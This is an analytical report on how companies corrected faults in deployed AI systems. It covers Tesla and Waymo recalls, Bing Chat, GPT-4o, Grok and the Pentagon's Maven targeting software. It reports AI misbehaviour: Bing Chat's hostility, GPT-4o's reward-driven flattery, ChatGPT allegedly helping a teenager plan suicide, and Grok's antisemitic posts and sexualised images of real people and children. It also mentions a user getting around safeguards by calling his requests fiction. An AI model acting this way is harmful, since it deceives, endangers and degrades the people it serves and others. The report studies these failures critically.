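By January 2026 Tesla had delivered the update to 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 percent of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is far higher than the 69 percent for vehicles recalled in 2018, but it does not show that the update works.

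On 25 April 2024, the day it finished documenting its original investigation, NHTSA opened another into the remedy. It had already found 20 crashes in cars with the update installed. Nine were frontal collisions, in six the car lost grip on a slippery road, and in five the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the remedy's five parts.

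| Problem | Change in the update |
|---|---|
| Drivers did not realise that Autosteer was off | An optional setting in which steering by hand switches off the cruise control as well |
| Drivers used Autopilot away from highways | Stricter checks on attention near traffic lights and stop signs |
| Drivers stopped paying attention as soon as Autopilot was on | More monitoring just after activation |
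| Drivers repeatedly ignored warnings | A one-week suspension from Autopilot |
| Alerts were easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models |

On cars already in use, owners had to turn on the optional setting in a menu, and they could turn it off while driving. Tesla had also altered the sensitivity of the new monitoring after release. When NHTSA's test centre covered the cabin camera and compared cars with and without the update, it found no difference in when the warnings began. Tesla had sent out separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes, and NHTSA wanted to know why these were not part of the recall.

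The remedy may have worked despite twenty crashes in about four months, because cars running the old software might have crashed forty times over the same distance. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, and for the reduction in crashes expected from each change. Anyone judging the remedy would need these figures, and customers have no power to demand them. There is no sign that NHTSA had closed the inquiry by late 2026, more than two and a half years after it began.

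NHTSA is also investigating how FSD, which Tesla now sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), performs in fog, dust and sun glare. The inquiry began in 2024, moved to a more advanced stage in March 2026 and covers 3.2 million cars. In nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, the software failed to detect in time that its cameras' view was impaired. Tesla released an update, but it would have affected only three of the nine crashes, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. NHTSA (2026) is now examining how well the updated software detects poor visibility and which cars can run it, along with six more recent incidents.

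Most companies that build driverless cars supplement cameras with other sensors, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Teslas rely on cameras alone. A remote update can make a Tesla warn its driver sooner or prevent it from driving itself in fog, but adding another sensor would require a retrofit.

### Who pays for a crash

Tesla says that drivers who ignore the road are to blame for their crashes. Two California juries agreed in Autopilot cases in 2023, but a federal jury in Miami did not.

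On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and looked for it. The car hit a parked SUV at about 62 miles per hour, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla said it did not have the full crash data, but the plaintiffs' experts recovered it from the car's computer. According to News Anyway, the data showed that the system had detected the parked SUV but had not given a collision warning.

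In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33 percent responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (*Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash*, The Independent). Tesla was still asking an appeals court to throw it out that November (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

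Tesla has since settled several other cases before trial. One concerned a driver who died in 2023 when his Tesla hit a parked fire engine, the type of crash that had prompted the original investigation. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reported that the judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to go ahead. The confidential settlement may compensate the family, but it means the public won't hear the evidence.

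If the Miami verdict stands, Tesla can expect to bear a larger share of the harm. So far, drivers of its cars and the people they hit have borne most of it.

### Waymo's slower route

Waymo's customers don't drive its cars, so it can't blame them for driving errors. It runs its own fleet, so it can collect data from every car and restrict all of them overnight.

Waymo has also moved more slowly. Baron recounts in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that the project began at Google in 2009 with freeways already in mind, but Waymo did not offer the public driverless freeway rides until November 2025. It opened its service city by city, and only some riders could take the freeway at first. By November 2026 Waymo operated in 15 metropolitan areas and gave more than half a million rides a week.

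Faults still reached the road. In September 2025 a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing. The school district in Austin documented 19 such cases, including one in which a student was still in the road. Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up buses. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, a car could stop correctly, calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. The recall covered software released from 20 August 2025 onwards, which suggests that an update introduced the fault.

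Waymo finished updating the affected cars on 17 November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into that remedy too, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update, according to RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

On freeways, Waymo's cars kept entering lanes closed for construction.

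| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April and May | More than a dozen incursions in California and Arizona; Waymo pauses freeway rides |
| June | Waymo recalls nearly 3,900 cars and updates their software |
| July | Freeway rides resume |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo restricts where its cars may drive |
| 9 November | Three more incidents |
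| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymo cars from its freeways; Waymo pauses freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars |

The dates and counts for October and November come mainly from Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Neither the summer's software update nor the restriction of 6 November stopped Waymo's cars from entering closed lanes. In another incident on 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, but its cars could keep driving at speed there, where road workers have little protection.

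When Waymo filed the recall for closed lanes, it had no permanent fix and could only keep the cars off freeways. It had already corrected the fault behind the other recall, which involved police directing traffic by hand. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* describes how a Waymo car stopped for an officer's signal on 8 May. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and the car drove on without permission and collided with another vehicle. Waymo completed the update on 6 November, six months after the crash.

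### How safe are Waymo's cars?

Waymo's safety evidence is much stronger than Tesla's. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported that November. It also claims a 95 percent reduction in serious crashes (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Two independent analyses of earlier data, by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI, supported its claim to be safer than human drivers (NPR, 2025, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*).

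The comparison still depends on Waymo's estimate of how people would have driven in the same places, and police never hear about some human crashes. Freeway rides had been open to the public for only about six months before the May pause, so they can't have contributed much to the total. The fleet's good record also combines many software versions, and a new release can behave differently from earlier ones. Even 270 million miles is too few to say much about deaths, since American drivers would on average cause only about three over that distance.

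An injury count also leaves out near misses, so a car that passes a school bus without hitting a child doesn't affect the 82 percent figure. Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers on average and still have a fault that is likely to kill someone eventually. The average is a good reason to keep the cars on city streets, but it doesn't justify leaving them on freeways while they still drive into construction zones.

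### What an outside regulator adds

Tesla and Waymo can both tell when a car has installed an update. A regulator can ask whether the update removed the hazard and demand the data needed to answer.

In April 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's "actually smart summon" feature, which lets owners move a car remotely through a car park, after Tesla had improved the software through several updates. The cars had bumped into gates, garage doors and parked vehicles, but no injuries were reported, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

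California went further with Waymo under rules adopted in April 2026, which let the state restrict one part of a driverless service without closing the rest. The company must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the state considers letting them back on freeways, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. In NHTSA's inquiries into Autopilot and the school buses, by contrast, the cars stayed in use while the regulator studied whether the remedies had worked.

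Regulators also depend heavily on what companies record. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency thinks some may have gone unreported as a result. The public learns even less. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents in the online file on FSD and poor visibility were fully redacted or contained only Tesla's requests for redaction.

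## Consumer chatbots: Bing Chat, GPT-4o and Grok

Carmakers answer to a regulator that can demand a recall, but chatbots had no equivalent regulator when Microsoft and Google hurried to release theirs in February 2023. ChatGPT had come out less than three months earlier and was gaining users at record speed. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, saw a chance to take business from Google, which dominated web search. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and Microsoft launched Bing Chat the next day. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance.

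In a launch advertisement, Google's chatbot Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years before. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in stock market value in a day. Bard was not yet open to the public, so the error misled hardly any users. In Microsoft's demonstration, Bing Chat also misstated figures from a company's accounts, which few people noticed at the time.

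### Bing Chat's quarrels

Microsoft first released Bing Chat as a test for selected people in more than 169 countries, according to its post on the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*. Within days, some of these testers were publishing hostile conversations. In one, which lasted about two hours, Bing Chat told a newspaper reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. In another, Newman reports in *Microsoft Responds to Feedback About Creepy AI*, it accused a user of trying to deceive and annoy it, and added, "I have been a good Bing".

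Microsoft told the press that it had not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for "social entertainment", according to Fortune (2023). That supports OpenAI's argument that a company cannot foresee everything the public will try. But Microsoft had already received a warning in November 2022, when a user complained on its support forum that a test chatbot called Sidney had become rude and insulting. Sydney was the internal name for Bing Chat, and Microsoft had been testing chatbots under that name in India since late 2020. It is not clear whether anyone responsible for the launch read the complaint.

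Microsoft found that the trouble tended to start in sessions of 15 or more questions. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior*, one reason was that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering. Microsoft also thought the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Both explanations fit how chatbots work. The program sends the model the conversation so far each time it needs a reply, so after a long argument, most of the input is arguing and the most likely continuation is more arguing.

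On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day (gHacks, *More Chatting, More Learning*). After five exchanges, the user had to start again with an empty conversation. Microsoft could introduce the cap quickly because it needed no change to the model. The session limit was also well below the 15 questions at which Microsoft had seen problems, so it should have prevented most of them. But the model still tended to respond to hostile users with hostility, and people with a good reason for a long conversation could no longer have one. Within about a month, Microsoft had raised the limits to ten exchanges per session and 120 per day (Windows Central, *Everything new for Bing*).

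Bing Chat's limited release partly served its purpose. Testers found the fault before Microsoft opened the chatbot to everyone, and most of them were curious people who knew they were using something new. The lasting effect was probably on competitors, who saw Microsoft launch a visibly unready chatbot, contain the problem in ten days and suffer little for it.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's scheduled annual developer event. IBTimes UK reports in *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* that lawsuits filed in 2025 allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chose the date to get ahead of Google, and that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to meet it.

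The claim about testing comes from a July 2024 Washington Post investigation, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party.

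OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", had tested the model extensively inside and outside the company, and had held back some audio and video features for further safety work. A member of the team that ran the tests said anonymously that a week had been enough to finish them, because staff had rehearsed for weeks and had human evaluators waiting in several cities. But he agreed that the timing had been squeezed, and said the team had concluded, "Let's not do it again."

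The two sides agree that the tests took one week but disagree about whether that was too short. OpenAI's defender said that in April the team had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders: if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that it had already tested. This was a real precaution because it gave the company something safer to release, but it also meant that a bad result would have changed which model OpenAI launched, not necessarily the launch date.

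It is less clear that the hurry caused the harm for which people later sued. The compressed tests covered catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defined as risks of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people. The employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, and nothing suggests that it should have failed. Testing whether a model helps to design a pathogen is unlikely to reveal how it responds to a lonely teenager over six months, even if the testers have more time. OpenAI would have needed a different test for that, with long conversations and people (or simulated users) in distress. The lawsuits allege that OpenAI compressed more of its safety work than the Post described. If so, a longer schedule might have left time for such a test.

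### The update that flattered users

By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. It finished rolling out one of them on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, several reward signals score the model's answers for qualities such as accuracy, safety and usefulness. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the use of fresh data and to memory, which lets the chatbot draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI believes that these changes, which had each looked beneficial by themselves, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting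 flattery.

To see how this can happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The combined score depends on how much weight the user ratings receive.

| Weight on users' thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
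|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | Honesty |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 | Honesty |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 | Flattery |

The score starts to favor flattery once thumbs ratings count for more than a third of it. This can happen even if nobody wants a flattering model, and a team that tried a weight of 30 percent would not see the change.

Before OpenAI released the update, its offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users. But some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' concerns, and later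 called this decision "the wrong call".

The update was almost certain to do well in the A/B test, because it had trained the model to earn users' approval and the test measured that approval. A small trial can also easily miss rare harm. If a flattering model seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 5,000 users would have about a 61 percent chance of including no such case. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If they all used the new version, 50,000 of them would be seriously harmed at that rate.

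People noticed the problem soon after the update was out. Many of the examples they posted were comic, with ChatGPT praising plainly terrible ideas. But when one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT supplied lines celebrating hunger, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes. OpenAI's staff watched the feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI took roughly two days from the end of the rollout to detect the problem, and about two more to fix it.

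OpenAI also changed its release process. It promised to treat personality, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and said it would announce even small changes, since it had released the sycophantic update without an announcement. These are sensible measures, and most companies would have published less, but outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI follows these procedures. Seven months later, GPT-5.1's references to goblins came from another reward whose side effects nobody had caught before release.

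### Deaths and lawsuits

The rollback removed the worst of the flattery but may not have addressed a more serious problem. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update, so the update had nothing to do with his death. In the rollback, OpenAI returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o.

His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, as summarised in *Objection* by Orlins, a lawyer and critic of the company, Raine started using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it about suicide. The complaint alleges that the chatbot discouraged him from letting his family find out and helped him plan his death. OpenAI's automatic monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, yet the conversations continued. If that is right, the company's software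 detected that a user was in danger, but nothing in the system got him help or led the company to recognise a fault in the product.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Raine had broken its terms of use, which required a parent's consent at his age. It said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services more than 100 times, and that he had got around its safeguards by saying he was building a character for a story. The family's lawyer objected that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using the product as designed. The referrals count in OpenAI's favour, but they also show that the model could repeatedly detect the danger without ending the conversation or alerting anyone.

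Cause is hard to prove in such cases. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would die by suicide whatever the chatbot wrote, and it may have kept others alive. Transcripts can't show what a user would have done without ChatGPT. Dates can also complicate a claim against one model. The mother of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old Canadian who died in July 2025, says her daughter expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times from January 2024 onwards, according to IBTimes UK. That period begins four months before GPT-4o's release and ends two months after the rollback.

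The cases have multiplied, but they are moving slowly. In February 2026 a California court ordered twelve lawsuits to be coordinated, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). They are now proceeding together in San Francisco. Their shared question is whether GPT-4o is a defective product, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents several of the plaintiffs. By June there were at least 18 lawsuits. In August the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' legal team, MLex reported in *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Separately, a federal judge has allowed a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself to go ahead, the Daily Journal reported in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

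State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe these complaints as mainly about false promises of safety. The states accuse the company of moving from one model to the next with too little testing, and cite sycophancy as evidence that it was trying to make users dependent. Private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco on 14 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

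In American law, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, but someone harmed by a service usually has to prove negligence. In suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts agree, the plaintiffs will have to prove negligence, and the single week of testing in 2024 will become much more important evidence.

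OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. It had already removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that August, when it launched GPT-5, but so many users protested that it restored the model for paying customers within days. Some compared the loss to losing a friend. These users fought to keep GPT-4o because of the same trait that made it risky for others. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, 21 months after its launch.

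### Grok's instructions

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI and Google, and offered its chatbot Grok as a blunter alternative to theirs. Grok has an account on X, Musk's social network, where anyone can ask it questions and it replies publicly.

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and also engaged in Holocaust denial. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt and then published the prompt, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Publishing the prompt let outsiders read Grok's instructions but did not prevent another bad change.

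xAI updated Grok at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025. Over the following day, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic insults and called itself "MechaHitler". In its apology, which Engadget covers in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said that the update had accidentally brought back old instructions. These told Grok, among other things, to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending people. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI paused Grok's replies. The company then deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the code around them and published the new prompt. It repaired this regression much faster than most.

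Outside experts doubted that the instructions were the only problem. During the episode, the computer scientist Talia Ringer suggested that the public was seeing an early version of Grok 4, which Musk was about to launch. In *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, a news report carried by Value The Markets, Ringer said that a real fix would probably require retraining the model and that filters or new prompts were only "Band-Aids". The company's more specific explanation came later and is probably right about what triggered the posts, but an instruction to match a user's tone does not mention Hitler. The model must have learned how to write such posts from its training data, and deleting the instruction left that ability in place. In November 2025 Grok posted Holocaust denial again, this time in French, and prosecutors in Paris added the posts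 to an existing investigation of X.

xAI also presented the episode as an example of learning from use, saying that X's millions of users let it identify faults quickly and update the model (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*, 2025). Users did find this fault quickly, but any tester could have found it by putting a few hostile posts to the changed chatbot, without Grok insulting Jewish people in public.

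xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after it paused Grok's replies. It published no safety report with the model, although its main American competitors usually published one with theirs. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission. An adviser to xAI said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, and a short summary of its tests appeared in late August, about six weeks after the public started using the model. The lack of a report at launch doesn't show that xAI skipped its tests, but people outside the company couldn't tell whether it had until the summary appeared.

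### Sexualised images

On 29 December 2025 X gave its users a simple way to have Grok alter photographs, including those of other people. Users immediately began asking Grok to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly.

MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, that Grok posted about three million sexualised images in that period, 23,000 of which showed children. To reach these figures, CCDH used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok posted in those 11 days. The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

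The totals differ partly because CCDH also counted men and children. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children, out of 4.6 million images, is less certain than it looks because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample. Even if CCDH classified every image correctly, sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000. The lower end is still about one sexualised image of a child every 50 seconds.

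The company restricted the feature in stages.

| Date | Restriction |
|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | Only paying users can have Grok edit images on X |
| 14 January | The Grok account on X stops editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users |
| 14 January | X blocks the creation of such images in countries where they are illegal |
| Early 2026 | The separate Grok app stops making images of real people in revealing clothing |
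| By October | The app blocks pornographic images for users in Britain; companion chatbots such as "Ani" stop sexual conversations there |

The dates of the feature's launch and first limits come from a report on Newswav, and the wording of the January rules from Dawn's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash*. The first restriction still let paying users use the feature. As soon as X announced the second, TechSpot noted reports that users could easily get around it. Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. Each restriction covered particular requests, countries or versions of Grok, but the underlying model could still make the images.

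Restrictions on Grok could not remove the images already in circulation. On 15 January, 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. Engadget reported in *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* that even after X removed a post, the image often stayed available at its direct address. The people in the photographs bore nearly all of this harm, and many had never used Grok.

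Apps that undress people in photographs had been a known problem for years, and a tester could have checked Grok for it in a minute by uploading a picture and asking. Either xAI did not run this test or it knew the result and released the feature anyway. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that xAI removed Grok's guardrails or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites reports that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. European law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, yet X had not mentioned Grok in any of its three reports, and in one it classed the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. In the same January, the Pentagon announced that it would put Grok on its networks.

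Regulators reacted quickly but have been slow to reach decisions. Some countries blocked Grok, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X in January and said in October that it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had broken the law. It could not investigate images made in the separate Grok app because British law did not fully cover chatbots, and the restrictions on the app came from negotiation instead. The European Commission opened a case on 26 January, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), and had not finished it by early December. *Soziale Medien* (inSüdthüringen) reports that the only fine the Commission had imposed on X under the Digital Services Act was an earlier one of €120 million.

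Since December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said removing such images after the harm is done is not nearly enough. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new law when it had not finished enforcing the existing one. Her doubt is reasonable, but unlike the older law, the ban makes it illegal to release such a system, not just to fail to manage what follows.

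### How the faults came to light

People outside the companies did much to reveal each of these faults, though OpenAI's staff were also watching in April 2025. The way the companies corrected the faults varied more than the way the faults were found.

| Fault | Who revealed it | Time from release to first correction | Effect of the correction on the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat's hostility | Early users and journalists | 10 days | None; it shortened conversations |
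| GPT-4o's flattery | Users and OpenAI's own monitoring | About 3 days | Removed the update, but not any older tendency to flatter |
| GPT-4o's replies to suicidal users | Families who read the conversations | More than a year | Unclear; the model stayed in use until February 2026 |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Readers of X | 16 hours | Removed the instructions, but left the model unchanged |
| Grok's sexualised images | Victims and other users of X | 11 days | None; it limited who could make which images |

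OpenAI's correction of the GPT-4o flattery update was the most thorough because the company could restore the previous version. Microsoft had no better-behaved version of Bing Chat to restore. In July 2025, xAI could restore better instructions for Grok, but it had no model to restore that had never learned to write antisemitic posts. In January 2026, xAI could have switched off Grok's image feature, as it had paused Grok's replies in July, but it chose to limit the feature instead.

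How fast a fault came to light depended mostly on who could see it. Grok's posts were public, so readers noticed them within hours and CCDH could draw a random sample. Flattery was private, but it affected so many users at once that they compared their experiences. Raine's conversations were also private, and they looked like ordinary use in the totals the company tracked, since a distressed user who talks to a chatbot for hours every day counts as engaged. His parents did not learn what ChatGPT had told him until after his death. Outside researchers cannot sample such conversations to estimate how common they are. If the San Francisco cases reach trial, the evidence OpenAI must hand over may give the public its first reliable figures.

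## Project Maven and the Pentagon's order to field new models within 30 days

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video with software, because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, points out that the software went from training to live use in under a year, whereas earlier military technology often spent years in limited trials. The analysts who first used Maven could check its results against the video, while people who use a chatbot often can't tell that an answer is wrong.

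### Retraining on local footage

Maven's developers trained the first version on archived drone video from the Middle East. In December 2017 a small team took it to a site in the region with more scrub and fewer buildings than in that video. Defense One reported that month that the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in its first days there, and about 80 percent after a little over a week and a handful of updates.

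This is probably the best military evidence that correcting a system already in use can work, though it is thin. The Pentagon did not publish the tests behind these figures, so outsiders can't tell how hard the footage was to analyze or how often the software marked something that wasn't there.

The fault was also unusually easy to correct. Analysts know what a truck looks like, so they could recognise a mistake within seconds and supply the right label. These labels came from the place where the software was used, and engineers could retrain it and install the new version within days. Mistakes did little harm, because the analysts were still watching the video themselves and the software did not choose targets.

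In a 2021 Air Force experiment, targeting software was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but rated its own confidence at 90 percent, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). The general who described the results blamed the training data. Finding this fault required people who knew the right answers, because it could not be detected from the software's confidence scores alone.

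Retraining for one place also doesn't guarantee accuracy elsewhere. Figures published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at about 60 percent, against 84 percent for human analysts, and below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. These figures aren't comparable with those from the 2017 tests, so they don't show that Maven got worse. But after seven years it was still wrong two and a half times as often as the analysts. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that nobody outside the program knows whether the gap has closed since.

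### The strike on the school in Minab

Google, an early Maven contractor, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. The software company Palantir now makes the Maven Smart System. By 2026, besides marking objects in video, Maven combined more than 150 kinds of data, helped commanders choose targets and recommended weapons. According to Military Times, it used Anthropic's AI model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes.

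The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Two American Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Reported death tolls range from 156 to nearly 200, including at least 120 children.

The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, so most of what the public knows comes from anonymous officials. People involved in the inquiry described a series of missed chances to the Los Angeles Times (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency still had the building coded as a military target when it passed the target to Central Command, which ran the attack. Three sources told CNN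 (2026) that commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence.

| Possible check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Satellite images | They showed walls and separate entrances by 2017 and a soccer pitch in 2018, but the target's classification stayed the same |
| Intelligence analysts | One noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system with no link to the main targeting database |
| Warnings in databases | Commanders bypassed warnings that information on some targets was badly out of date |
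| Maven | Some staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent information, for reasons that remain unclear |
| Civilian-protection staff | Cuts had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one, and nobody from these units reviewed the site |

The main dispute is over Maven's part in the strike. Officials involved in the inquiry blame staff who relied on it too much, along with old intelligence and the rush to finish the target list. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame, not AI. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, says people made the final decisions about what to attack, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. No published evidence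 shows that AI chose the school by itself.

President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

Apart from Trump's, these accounts are largely compatible. Palantir may have had no duty to check the data, but staff may still have counted on its software to check it. A human decision adds little protection if the person deciding sees only the same outdated file, a problem Patriot crews also faced in 2003.

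After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies. If that is right, the check was feasible, and the military could have asked for it before the war. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, says militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) also quotes him as saying the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

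A trial of the whole targeting process might have saved the school. Testers could have planted outdated files among the targets and watched whether staff working at wartime speed caught them, which would have shown that people were relying on a check that did not exist. More tests of Maven's image recognition would probably not have helped, because the error was in a database.

In 2017 analysts corrected Maven using what they could see on the screen. The planners of the Minab strike had no such view of the school, and the error emerged only after the missiles had landed. In March, without waiting for the inquiry, the deputy defence secretary made Maven an official long-term program and told all the services to adopt it by September.

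### What Hegseth ordered in January

Seven weeks before the strike, on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on military AI for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. It describes AI as a race in which "speed wins". The memorandum applies a similar preference for speed to nearly everything the Pentagon does with AI, but it could not have caused the fault in Maven's data, which was years old by then.

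| Provision | Effect |
|---|---|
| "AI Model Parity" | The Pentagon's AI office must arrange with vendors to make the latest models deployable within 30 days of public release; this becomes a main criterion for buying models |
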